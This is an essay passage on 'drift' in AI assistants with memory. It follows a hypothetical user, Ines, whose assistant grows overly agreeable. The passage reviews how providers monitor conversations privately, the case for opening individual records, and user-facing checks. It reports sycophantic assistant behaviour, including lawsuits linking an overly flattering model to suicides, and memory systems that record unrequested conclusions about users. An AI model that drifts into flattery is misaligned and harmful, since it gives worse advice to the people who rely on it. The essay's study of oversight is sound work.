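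The researchers never saw a conversation. Anthropic ran their questions through the system, paid for the runs and decided what to release. Under the agreements, it could object to a write-up only over accuracy, user privacy, confidential company information or details that could help people break its rules. Its staff read every cluster description before handing it over. Depending on the study, they removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters, which covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic says it kept most descriptions of misuse and cut only those that explained how users got around its safeguards. It later published the data the researchers had received, after privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify any user.

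Nobody could check the answers against real Claude conversations, so the teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each question, the Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared its labels with a Claude model's (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*). The labels agreed only 56% of the time at first, so the team reworded the questions until agreement reached 100%.

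That is a weak test, because the team measured the final score on the same conversations it had used to improve the wording. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

The Stanford team also tried the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. For each question, it calculated H/log K, where K is the number of possible answers and H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of the shares pⱼ that each answer received. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. The question about how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75. A high score means the answers vary between conversations, but they may still be wrong.

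The final study had 17 questions and 249,834 conversations. People directed the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. Something slowed or blocked the user's progress in about half, and in 78.7% of those the user actively tried to fix the problem. Users who challenged Claude's reasoning were especially likely to get productive results, doing so in 81.5% of cases. Among conversations with a task to assess, 56% involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or carried high stakes. Anthropic's announcement reported this as "over half of Claude conversations", but a third of conversations had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is nearer 37%.

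The Oxford group's early results are more relevant to Ines's problem. People tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The results don't show which came first. But if disagreement provokes complaints, an assistant that drifts towards agreement may draw fewer of them, and a provider that relied on complaints to detect drift would miss it.

METR is estimating how much time Claude Code saves. Its preliminary findings suggest that newer models save more than older ones. Neither Oxford nor METR had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the results in August.

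### Finding mistakes without reading

The pilot also exposed a serious weakness in the system, which depends on Claude's answers. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic concedes that "these errors are hard to catch" because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. Testing questions on WildChat first helped less than they had hoped, because its users tend more towards casual and creative chats than Claude's do. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a wording mistake had distorted the results.

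A question that forces an answer is especially risky. Anthropic gives the example of asking for each user's attitude towards running. Claude might classify someone who wants book recommendations as disliking running, inferring that they prefer to sit still. An analyst looking for drift could make the same mistake by asking what was wrong with Claude's advice in every conversation, because Claude would find a fault even in good advice. The question needs a "nothing notable" option, or the analyst should first select the conversations where something seems to have gone wrong.

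Researchers who can read the text can check a sample of it for mistakes. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an earlier study of readable transcripts, the researcher worried that software might have mistaken messages written by a model for messages typed by a person. The researcher checked 100 random messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. METR could not check Anthropic's data this way.

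Other records can sometimes take the place of reading. In a separate study of coding sessions, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic logs of code changes. The logs showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions Claude had labelled as creating or modifying code. METR compared Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. Career advice is harder to check, because no log records whether Ines needed a challenge.

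### Systems at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google's closest equivalent is OCTO, a clustering tool from Google DeepMind. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) applied it to 14.65 million interactions with the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and the free version of its programming interface. Filters removed personal details, including health information, before any model summarised the text. The pipeline then discarded the full text, grouped the summaries and dropped every cluster with fewer than ten users. Removing health information protects people like Ines, but it could also remove any mention of the anxiety that explains why her assistant went wrong.

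OpenAI relies more on fixed categories. For OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, automated tools sorted the messages and the researchers read none of them. Some of the analysis took place in a "data clean room", which ran only approved queries and gave results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. These limits apply only to the research and don't stop OpenAI from having people read messages for other purposes, as happened in Project Lily.

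Tamkin and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Suri and others in 2024, that sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 broad categories. Several of that study's researchers also helped develop TnT-LLM, another method for grouping and summarising large collections of text.

All these systems need the provider to hold conversations in a form its computers can read, so they don't satisfy people who want memories closed to the provider. Google has built a system that comes closer. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it analyses transcripts from the Recorder app on Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it. Inside a trusted execution environment, a small model answers a question such as "is the user frustrated?" Google receives only the totals, with random noise added.

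The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published result. In its simplest form, the rule considers two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's contribution. A program M satisfies the rule if, for every set of possible results R,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Google used ε = 1 for its published example, so adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7. The limit holds whatever question the analyst asks, even one written to single out Ines. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) adds that outsiders can detect a breach of the system's privacy properties without Google's cooperation, although the guarantee still depends on the sealed hardware.

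The same system can run a model that rates the phone's AI-written summaries, so developers can measure the summaries' quality on private data they never see. In principle, a provider could rate the advice of assistants with memory in the same way. For now, scale is a constraint. According to slides from a 2026 talk, published by USENIX (2026), Google's limit is around 100,000 inputs per batch, using a model far smaller than those behind the main chatbots.

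Google researchers have also designed Urania, a stricter alternative to Clio. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, object that Clio's privacy depends on how well a model follows instructions to leave out private details. Urania instead adds noise when it forms the clusters and again when it counts keywords in them. A model then writes each description from the common keywords alone, which might include "interview" and "anxiety" but would not include the name of Ines's freight company. Stricter privacy settings produced fewer and less precise clusters, but other models comparing the descriptions still chose Urania's up to 70% of the time in one evaluation.

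### Tracking an assistant over time

Drift is a change over time, so establishing it takes repeated surveys, which could reveal a fault that affects many people. Suppose a provider samples 250,000 conversations a month, 5,000 of them about careers, and its assistants normally challenge the user in 40% of those. In March, a faulty background process makes one assistant in ten stop challenging its user, and the rate falls to 36%. That drop would stand out, because chance alone would usually move the rate by only about one percentage point.

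The analyst would still have to rule out a new model or a change in what people were asking as the cause. The Stanford data include the version of Claude used in each conversation, so checking for a new model is feasible. A label showing whether memory was on would help more, because a fault in the memory process should not affect users without memory.

No provider appears to have published a study of this kind. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) comes closest in length, with regularly updated figures from July 2024 to September 2026, but it tracks how people use ChatGPT, not how ChatGPT treats them. Google's ATLAS covers two weeks. Anthropic plans to track Claude's estimates of how much time it saves people. METR's sample spans the release of a new Claude model, so its comparison reflects changes to the shared model, which the definition of drift excludes.

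Clio's interface can already show how a cluster's make-up changes over time, but Anthropic draws a new random sample for each outside study, partly to make it harder to identify people by combining results. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows the same users over time.

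## The case for opening individual records when there is cause

The case for opening a person's records is that rare, serious faults can be diagnosed only from the record in which they occur. A provider could learn from monthly summaries that one assistant in ten had stopped challenging its user, but not which sentence in Ines's profile had caused hers to stop.

Ines's instance told her to withdraw from an interview after the app had put a profile line about criticism and an April chat about her manager into its context. To find the cause, an engineer would ask the interview question with both items in context, with only the line, with only the chat, and with neither. If the bad advice appeared only with both, the combination would be the cause. A tester could reproduce the problem with a synthetic user, but would have little reason to try that combination before seeing her record.

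Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss a single extreme case, however serious, because it looks for patterns across many conversations, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. They treat its clusters as leads that somebody still has to check.

Too much agreement can be dangerous. Cox mentions lawsuits alleging that an overly sycophantic ChatGPT model, 4o, contributed to several suicides. Many people shared that model, and a provider can test a shared model without opening anyone's memories. If one user's instance drifted into the same behaviour, it might harm that user just as badly without noticeably changing any average across users.

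The argument is much weaker for mild faults. If Ines's assistant did nothing worse than overpraise her spreadsheets, a stranger reading her late-night chats would probably wrong her more than the flattery did.

### Exceptions that already exist

Providers already open records for other reasons. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it keeps the small clusters that a research run would drop and skips the final privacy audit. A few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts, and designated reviewers can read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Anthropic used this process to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and a network that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. It doesn't automatically ban users for appearing in a cluster, since some of them might be innocent.

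There can be cause to open individual records without suspicion of a particular person. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to American politics, "even if only loosely". Staff then studied clusters of these conversations. Some clusters were harmless requests to explain the political system, and others led to further runs of the analysis, limited manual reading and some bans.

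OpenAI first uses software to scan users' content and behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a trained reviewer then reads the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer study. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police.

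OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may read consumer content to deal with misuse, help a user who contacts support, troubleshoot the product, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. Troubleshooting could plausibly cover drift, so OpenAI might not need to change its policy to open Ines's records.

Google has people review some Gemini chats for quality and others for safety. Quality reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write a better one. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users can keep future chats out of quality review by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but safety review continues. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy.

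### Contractors who could see memories

OpenAI's Project Lily is the review that comes closest to an inspection for drift, though it is unrelated to rule-breaking. Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for the project to rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies, sometimes after reading whole conversations. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

The contractors could not see usernames, but they could see a summary of the user's memories above each prompt. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that the summary sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal details but acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

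A contractor who opened Ines's June conversation might therefore have seen the line about criticism just above the advice to withdraw. That is better evidence than a summary of the conversation alone. But the contractor would not have seen the January answer, or what the same model would have said with an empty memory store. Without her username, they also couldn't have told her or corrected her profile. Their rating would have helped OpenAI train the shared model, which might have reduced flattery for everybody while leaving the line in her profile.

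Project Lily is also an awkward precedent for access with cause, because its contractors didn't need a reason to suspect a conversation before reading it. Ines would have lost some of her privacy without getting her assistant repaired.

### What sets off a safety review

Safety reviews mostly look for dangerous or distressed users. OpenAI's software searches for signs of threats, violence, weapons, harassment and attempts to bypass its safeguards. It also checks for distress in teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

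In its 2024 safety runs, Anthropic scored how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. A chat about favourite books was the example of a 1, and explicit threats of violence were a 5. Ines's June conversation, in which a worried woman gets kind advice about an interview and nobody breaks a rule, would probably score 1 or 2.

Her January conversation contained the better advice but might have been more likely to attract attention. When Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications, Tamkin and colleagues suspected the cause was the personal information in those documents, which can make a request look like an attempt to track somebody.

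Providers could adapt some of their existing monitoring systems to detect drift. OpenAI already looks for risks that become clear only across several conversations, because one message can seem harmless alone. A program that tracks a user's talk of violence over months could also track how often the assistant disagrees with the user. It would need a different trigger, though, and someone would have to decide how much change justifies opening a record.

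### A trigger for drift, and its false alarms

One possible trigger is a change in the notes. A program could compare successive versions of a profile and flag edits that turn a preference into a need, which would have caught the edit to Ines's profile in May. Another is a behavioural test that compares the instance's answers with the memory-free model's and reports only the difference in score. A complaint from the user could be a third.

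Any of these will sometimes flag people whose assistants are fine. Suppose a million people each use an assistant with memory, and one in a thousand of those assistants has drifted seriously. The behavioural test catches 90% of those that have drifted and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are invented, but the test would be good by most standards.

It would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 drifted instances. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Of the 10,890 records a reviewer might then open, only about 8% would contain the fault. In general, if p is the share of instances that have drifted, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of healthy instances it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

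ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Drift is rare, so the share of healthy instances the test wrongly flags, f, matters most. For at least half the alarms to be real, f could be no more than about 0.09%.

Running a second test on everyone flagged would help a great deal if the two tests made unrelated mistakes, but they probably wouldn't. For example, someone who has just lost a parent may have an assistant that is gentle for good reason, and it would differ from the memory-free model on every test. The third row of the table covers the case where half the false alarms recur in this way. The fourth covers the case where the provider tests only 10,000 people who have complained of a change, and one in 20 of them has an instance that has drifted.

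| Who is tested | Records flagged | Really drifted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, once | 10,890 | 900 | 8% |
| Everyone, with a second, unrelated test | 910 | 810 | 89% |
| Everyone, with a second test, when half the false alarms repeat | 5,855 | 810 | 14% |
| People who complain, once | 545 | 450 | 83% |

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If they all had memory and OpenAI tested each user's assistant once, these rates would produce about 9.8 million alarms. At ten minutes a record, reviewers would spend about 1.6 million hours reading, mostly the records of people whose assistants had nothing wrong with them.

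A model that judges the conversations might well do worse than 1%. Anthropic warned its outside researchers that cluster descriptions can make a minor fault sound serious, for example by describing mere agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". It attributes this partly to prompts that favour clear descriptions of harm and partly to Claude's tendency to name a problem. That bias is useful for drawing up a list of things to investigate, but harmful if every item leads to somebody's private records being opened.

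If the provider tests only when a user complains, a high share of the alarms are real after a single test, because the user has already noticed something. But Ines won't complain for as long as she likes the June assistant, so this approach would miss her. The provider could instead test everyone automatically and open records in stages. It would ask the user before any person looked, open only the notes whose removal changes the answer, and turn to the conversations only if the notes didn't explain the fault. In most false alarms, the user would then get a puzzling message, but no stranger would read their memories.

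### Records that users hand over

If a user agrees to have their AI's memories inspected, much of the objection disappears. Providers already obtain conversations with users' consent, although users may not realise how much they are sharing.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT can make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. When Keep Activity is off, feedback on a single Gemini answer lets Google collect the last 24 hours of chats, along with uploads and any material those chats drew from connected services such as email. Specially trained teams review this data, and Google may keep it for up to three years.

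That day's records might still be too little to show drift, because they would contain the advice Ines got in June but not the January answer that makes it look wrong. She might also click thumbs up. A support request would suit her better, because an engineer could ask for particular notes and explain why, but she would have to be dissatisfied enough to write.

The provider could also recruit volunteers in advance. METR's sample in the 2026 pilot came only from Claude Code users who had opted in to helping improve Anthropic's models. Constantin says Anthropic likewise has people review chats for that purpose only if the user has switched the setting on.

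People who agree may differ from people who refuse in ways that matter for drift. Suppose 40% of users agree and 1% of their instances have drifted. Anxious people might both confide more in an assistant and refuse more often, so suppose the rate among those who refuse is 3%. The true rate is then 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.2%, but the volunteers suggest 1%. If c is the share who agree, and d₁ and d₀ are the rates among those who agree and those who refuse, the error is

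(1 − c)(d₁ − d₀)

The formula doesn't include sample size, so recruiting more people of the same kind wouldn't help. The error could also be in the opposite direction if people who trust their assistants are more likely to volunteer and also confide more in them.

The bias from studying only volunteers matters less for METR's study than it would for a count of drifted assistants. METR wanted to compare use before and after the release of a new model, and the same consent rule applied in both periods. A provider estimating drift could check for the bias by running an automated test on everyone and comparing volunteers with the rest. But the test would still process the data of people who said no.

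Volunteers are more useful for diagnosis. If an engineer finds the phrase that misleads the model in one volunteer's memory store, the finding may apply to thousands of people who refused. But volunteers can't help if the fault occurs only in the kind of store that nobody volunteers.

### When there is no record to open

Some customers pay for an agreement that the provider will keep none of their data. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from all Clio runs, including those for safety.

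Other organisations choose how long to keep records. Google lets Workspace administrators delete Gemini conversations after periods such as three months, 18 months or three years, or keep them indefinitely. If history is off, Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours. In that case, if a fault took six months to develop, most of the conversations showing it would be gone by then, although a memory store kept elsewhere might survive.

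These customers' agents can still drift, because an agent's notes may sit on the customer's own servers while the model provider keeps nothing. Only the customer can then inspect them. A software company may be able to do that well, since it has engineers and wants its agents to work.

An employee could be worse off under this arrangement than under inspection by the provider. If Ines had used a work account, the person with access to her April chat might report to the manager she was complaining about.

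Allowing access with cause also gives a provider a reason to keep everyone's old records for longer, even though it will investigate only a few users. An engineer can't compare a user's June memory store with the January one unless both were saved. Saving old profiles but not old conversations would reduce the privacy risk, but there would still be a longer record for courts to demand or thieves to steal.

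### How exceptions widen

Critics of access with cause expect the list of causes to grow. OpenAI, for example, has broadened its criteria for telling the police. In June 2025 its software flagged an account for possible violence, and the company banned the account after human review. The reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI didn't contact the police. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the account's 18-year-old owner had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

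Later that month OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would report them. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account. She also promised to keep strengthening the criteria and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

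Each of these changes is easy to defend, and OpenAI's critics in this case thought it had done too little with what it saw. But companies face more pressure to act on records than to leave them unread, because ministers summon a company to a meeting when it fails to act on a record and somebody dies, while a harmless person whose chats are needlessly read by a reviewer usually never finds out.

Drift would be especially prone to this kind of growth because it is much vaguer than violence. A rule that lets staff open records when an assistant has become "too agreeable" could expand to cover political opinions or unconventional medical choices. A reviewer who opened Ines's store to examine her assistant might also find evidence that she had broken a rule. A provider could forbid staff to use such evidence against the user, but it would probably make an exception for threats to life, and that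 exception could expand too.

Supporters can answer with safeguards, of which access logs are the most common. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to users' content. Logs deter employees from snooping but don't restrain the company itself. Project Lily's contractors were doing authorised work, so even a perfect log would have shown nothing improper.

Requiring a second person to approve the opening of each record would add an independent judgement, particularly if that person worked outside the team making the request. This works best when there are few requests, because someone who has to decide on 10,890 records, 92% of them false alarms, will soon approve them by habit.

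Notifying the user is more promising when the concern is drift than when it is misuse. Police and safety teams have reasons not to warn a suspect, but Ines is not a suspect, and telling her beforehand would not spoil the investigation. She could refuse, or choose which notes to show. Current practice falls well short of this. According to Constantin, OpenAI didn't answer when reporters asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and it pointed to a help page after the story was published. OpenAI lets people appeal a ban, but if a reviewer reads a flagged chat and finds it harmless, the user has no ban to appeal.

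An outside auditor could review the inspections that users never see. The auditor could draw entries at random from the access log, check the stated reason against what the reviewer opened, and publish how many records staff opened, for which causes, and how often they found a fault. Those figures would show whether staff were opening records for a growing number of causes. If staff found a fault in only one record in twelve, the auditor could require a stricter trigger before staff opened any more.

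## The case for letting users inspect their own assistants

Ines can read her own memory store without invading anybody's privacy, because its contents came from her and her assistant. She is also the best judge of whether many of its notes are true. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery that a cake-loving friend would enjoy, and whose assistant wrongly concludes that the allergy is gone. An engineer reading that note would have no reason to doubt it, but the user would spot the mistake immediately.

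With better tools, a user could correct false notes, see which notes affect an answer and undo a change in the assistant's behaviour. Today's settings pages mainly help users correct false notes.

### What users can view and change

Claude's memory is the easiest to read because users can open all its topic files. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, one correction applies to every later conversation. Claude also links to any old chat it refers to. However, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories Claude saved from it, so a note about Ines's manager could remain after the April conversation is deleted.

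ChatGPT has made its memory harder to inspect line by line. The older system shows users a list of saved entries, with a version history on some plans, while the newer one shows only a summary of the generated profile. A "Sources" list under some answers names the chats, memories or emails that contributed, but OpenAI warns that it may not show everything that shaped the answer. The line about criticism could therefore affect Ines's June advice without appearing in the summary or the Sources list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, one user asks for a way to pin exact memories so that ChatGPT can't rewrite or merge them, which would have prevented the change from "prefers" to "needs".

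ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. This could make drift harder to notice. Ines's assistant might stop mentioning her anxiety while still softening its advice because of it, and she would lose her best clue that the memory was affecting the advice.

Gemini users mostly control the sources of its memory. They can add facts by hand, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains, and they can delete chats or disconnect services such as Gmail. To remove a fact that came from a connected service, they have to delete chats and disconnect the service, and Google says deleting the original email or photo may take days to affect Gemini. Gemini also uses insights derived from a user's photos, and Google's instructions don't explain how to read them.

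| Assistant | Users can view | Users can change | Users can export | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Profile summary or saved entries; sources of some answers | Correct or delete items; turn memory off | Chat history | Details missing from the summary; other influences on an answer |
| Claude | All topic files; links to past chats | Edit or delete each file; pause or reset memory | Chats and memory | Possibly which topic files shaped an answer |
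| Gemini | Chats, saved facts and connected services | Add facts; delete chats; disconnect services | Chat activity, through Google Takeout | Insights derived from photos; how software selected material for an answer |

Users can also ask the assistant what it remembers, which OpenAI suggests to those who want more detail than the summary gives. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* reported unfinished code for a Gemini button that sends the question "What do you know about me?" The reply would be easy to read, but a model generates a new one each time and could leave out or reword an important note.

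Companion apps, which offer friendship or role-play, can be harder to check because some save their own conclusions about the user. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes one called Miru, which has instructions to track the user's emotional triggers and how the relationship has developed. The user never confirms these conclusions. N.E.K.O, another companion, stores a conversation only if the user joined in, and records any corrections the user makes.

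### Moving memories and storing them locally

Users can now move their memories from one provider to another, mostly by copy and paste. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that users can give their old assistant to request a list of everything it has stored, word for word where possible. The user pastes the reply into Claude, which saves the key information as new entries. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini accepts pasted memories, as well as whole chat histories in files of up to 5 gigabytes. That help page excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces the import tools for UK users.

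Portability gives Ines a way to get a second opinion. She could ask another company's assistant about the interview before importing anything, and it might tell her to go. But the two answers could differ because the models differ, so a different answer wouldn't prove that her notes were the cause. If she imported the notes first, the line about criticism might come with them and spoil the new assistant's advice too. She would also be giving a second company her most private records. Google, for example, saves imported chats to the user's activity and uses them to improve its services, including by training models.

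Users can make a cleaner comparison when the memory is stored on their own device. For example, an application that uses Anthropic's memory tool could keep its notes on the user's laptop. The user could then copy the folder each month and compare January's files with June's line by line, without depending on the provider to keep old versions.

### What 80 people's ChatGPT memories contained

Researchers can study memory stores without a provider's cooperation if users share their own. In data donation, people obtain their records from a company and give them to researchers. In Europe, people can use a legal right of access to obtain these records. Dash and colleagues used data donation for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, published in February 2026.

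The 80 donors came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and used it actively for at least 90 days. ChatGPT saved each memory entry with an internal tool called "bio", which left a message in the chat history. Dash and colleagues searched the donated histories for those messages and traced each one back to what the user had just typed. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the donors.

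ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a detected request. The researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found them for 84 entries. This search could count a question about how to save money as a request, and miss a request in unexpected wording. The terms they list are also English, while 30 of the 65 donors with memories wrote mainly in other languages. But a larger analysis, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 donors and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6%.

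The sensitivity figures are rougher. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each entry using the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and on a sample of 100 entries its labels matched those of human readers only 74% of the time on average. GPT-4o labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing specially protected data, such as health information. The shares are higher when counted by donor, with 91% having personal data somewhere in memory and 35% having health information.

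GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of entries, and on this it agreed with human readers 93% of the time. But the category was very broad. Of these entries, nearly three-quarters recorded a desire, which could be a life goal or just a preference, so "prefers short answers" might count. Only 14% recorded an emotion. One entry that Dash and colleagues print describes a user who "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT", partly because they have limited access to doctors. An inspector looking for drift would want to know how ChatGPT used that note.

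The last of the main findings, that 84% of the content was grounded in what users said, comes from a measure of shared wording. For each memory, the researchers calculated

(tokens in the memory that also appear in the user's history) / (all tokens in the memory)

and the average was 84%. The history included ChatGPT's own earlier memories as well as the user's messages. When they compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the average fell to 47%. Shared wording can also conceal a change of meaning. "Ines needs reassurance" would score 100% if she had once written that a printer needs ink and, in another chat, that her sister wanted reassurance.

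In a second test, based on meaning, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically from what they said. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that it had no access to. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Most of the memories were therefore reasonably faithful when ChatGPT wrote them. The study did not track whether a background process changed them over the next five months.

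The donors don't represent all ChatGPT users. Nearly three-quarters were men, two-thirds were under 35, and almost all lived in Europe or the United States. People with the most intimate histories may also be the least willing to donate them. Donation can also expose other people. Garimella found details identifying someone else in the memories of 205 of the 766 donors. Ines is entitled to read what she wrote about her manager, but the manager has no say in whether she donates it.

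For drift, the main limitation is that Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had stored, not how those memories changed its advice. They compared answers to 36 queries, but only to test whether rewording a question to protect privacy made the answer less useful. Their method would probably also miss newer generated profiles, because a background process can rewrite a profile without leaving a message in any chat.

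### Do users look, and do they notice?

Many users seem not to know what their assistants have stored. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that some of the 18 Chinese users studied thought that memory lasts only for a single conversation, which gives them no reason to check for old notes.

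Even people who want to remove something find it difficult. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, surveyed 146 people in the United States who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some learned only later that it had kept the information. Others had trouble searching long memory lists, and some did nothing because they didn't know what would work. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted this, so the survey doesn't measure how common it is. None of these studies measured how often users open their memory pages.

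Users notice when a memory makes a single reply obviously wrong. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a user asked their AI companion for something iced to cool down, and it reminded them to avoid cold things. Another companion abandoned a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. These replies clashed with what the user wanted at that moment. Drift towards agreement doesn't cause such a clash, because each reply is a little more welcome than the last.

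The conversation may not contain any clue either. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that without memory, flattery is usually a response to something in the user's current message, but a memory system can bring back an old belief that the user hasn't repeated. When Ines asked about withdrawing in June, she didn't need to mention that criticism upsets her, because the app had already supplied that information.

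Showing Ines the alternative answer could help. Jain and colleagues gave participants pairs of political explanations, one written with the participant's chat history and one without. About half the time, participants rated the two differently for how well they reflected their own views, so people can see an effect of their history in some side-by-side comparisons but not in others. But judging whether an explanation reflects your views is easier than judging whether a comforting answer is bad advice. If Ines saw both answers about her interview, she might still choose the one that let her stay at home.

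### A check that reports only to the user

A program could make these comparisons regularly, so that Ines wouldn't have to suspect anything first. *ConMem* (2026) describes a suitable basic method. A model answers a question twice under the same instructions, once with a particular memory and once without it. A second model then compares the answers without being given the memory or told which answer used it.

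To turn this into a check for drift, the program could include 40 questions, each describing a plan with a definite weakness, such as "I've been offered an interview but I'm tired. Should I cancel?" Ines's assistant would answer each question with her memory store, searching for relevant notes as it does in normal chats. The same version of the model would also answer each question with an empty store. The program would need to discard the test chats afterwards so that the invented dilemmas don't end up in her profile.

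The judging model would then decide whether each answer raised the weakness in the plan. It should not simply look for gentle language. In *OP-Bench* (2026), answers written with memory contained more deferential and agreeable wording, which a program could easily count. But Ines asked for a softer tone, and a softly worded answer can still tell her to go to the interview.

Only questions on which the two answers differ provide evidence. Suppose that 28 pairs are alike in this respect. In the other 12, the memory-free model raises the weakness 11 times when Ines's assistant does not, and the reverse happens once. If memory made no difference, each of the 12 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 11 going against her assistant would be

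(12 + 1) / 2¹² = 13/4,096 ≈ 0.3%

The chance of a false alert is low enough to justify alerting one user. If a million users with healthy assistants each got 12 differing pairs of answers, about 3,200 would receive a false alert and waste a few minutes comparing answers.

The program would then have to find which notes are responsible. It could remove each note in turn and see whether the advice improves. This works if the fault needs both the profile line and the April chat, since removing either one fixes it. It fails if Ines's store contains both "needs reassurance" and "criticism upsets her" and either note alone causes the fault, because the other remains. Testing each note alone in an otherwise empty store, as *ConMem* does, catches that case but misses faults that need two notes together. A thorough program would do both, at least for the notes it had retrieved for the affected questions.

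Ines would then see a plain message: "When your assistant uses your notes, it questions your plans less often." Below it would be a few pairs of answers, with the relevant notes and buttons to edit, pause or keep them. Saving an encrypted copy of the store every month would allow a better comparison, between answers based on June's notes and answers based on January's. Personalization is supposed to make answers somewhat different from those given with an empty store, but a large difference from January would show that something had changed.

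The answers have to come from the model Ines normally uses, because a small model on her phone might react differently to the notes. An ordinary provider could generate them on its servers and promise to send the result only to her. A private assistant could generate them in a trusted execution environment and run the judging model there or on her phone. The extra computation would be noticeable but not prohibitive. If Ines used her assistant as often as the students in Jain and colleagues' study used their chatbot, she would ask about 200 questions a month. A monthly check would add 80 answers, plus the judging. A check every three months would average about 27 answers a month.

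She could still disagree that the change is bad. A provider could make the alert more persuasive by asking her in January, before any drift, how much she wants her assistant to challenge her. If she had answered "tell me when I'm avoiding something", the June alert could quote her. She would have every right to change her mind, but she would be choosing between two assistants she had seen, which she can't do now.

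### Objections from the debate on client-side scanning

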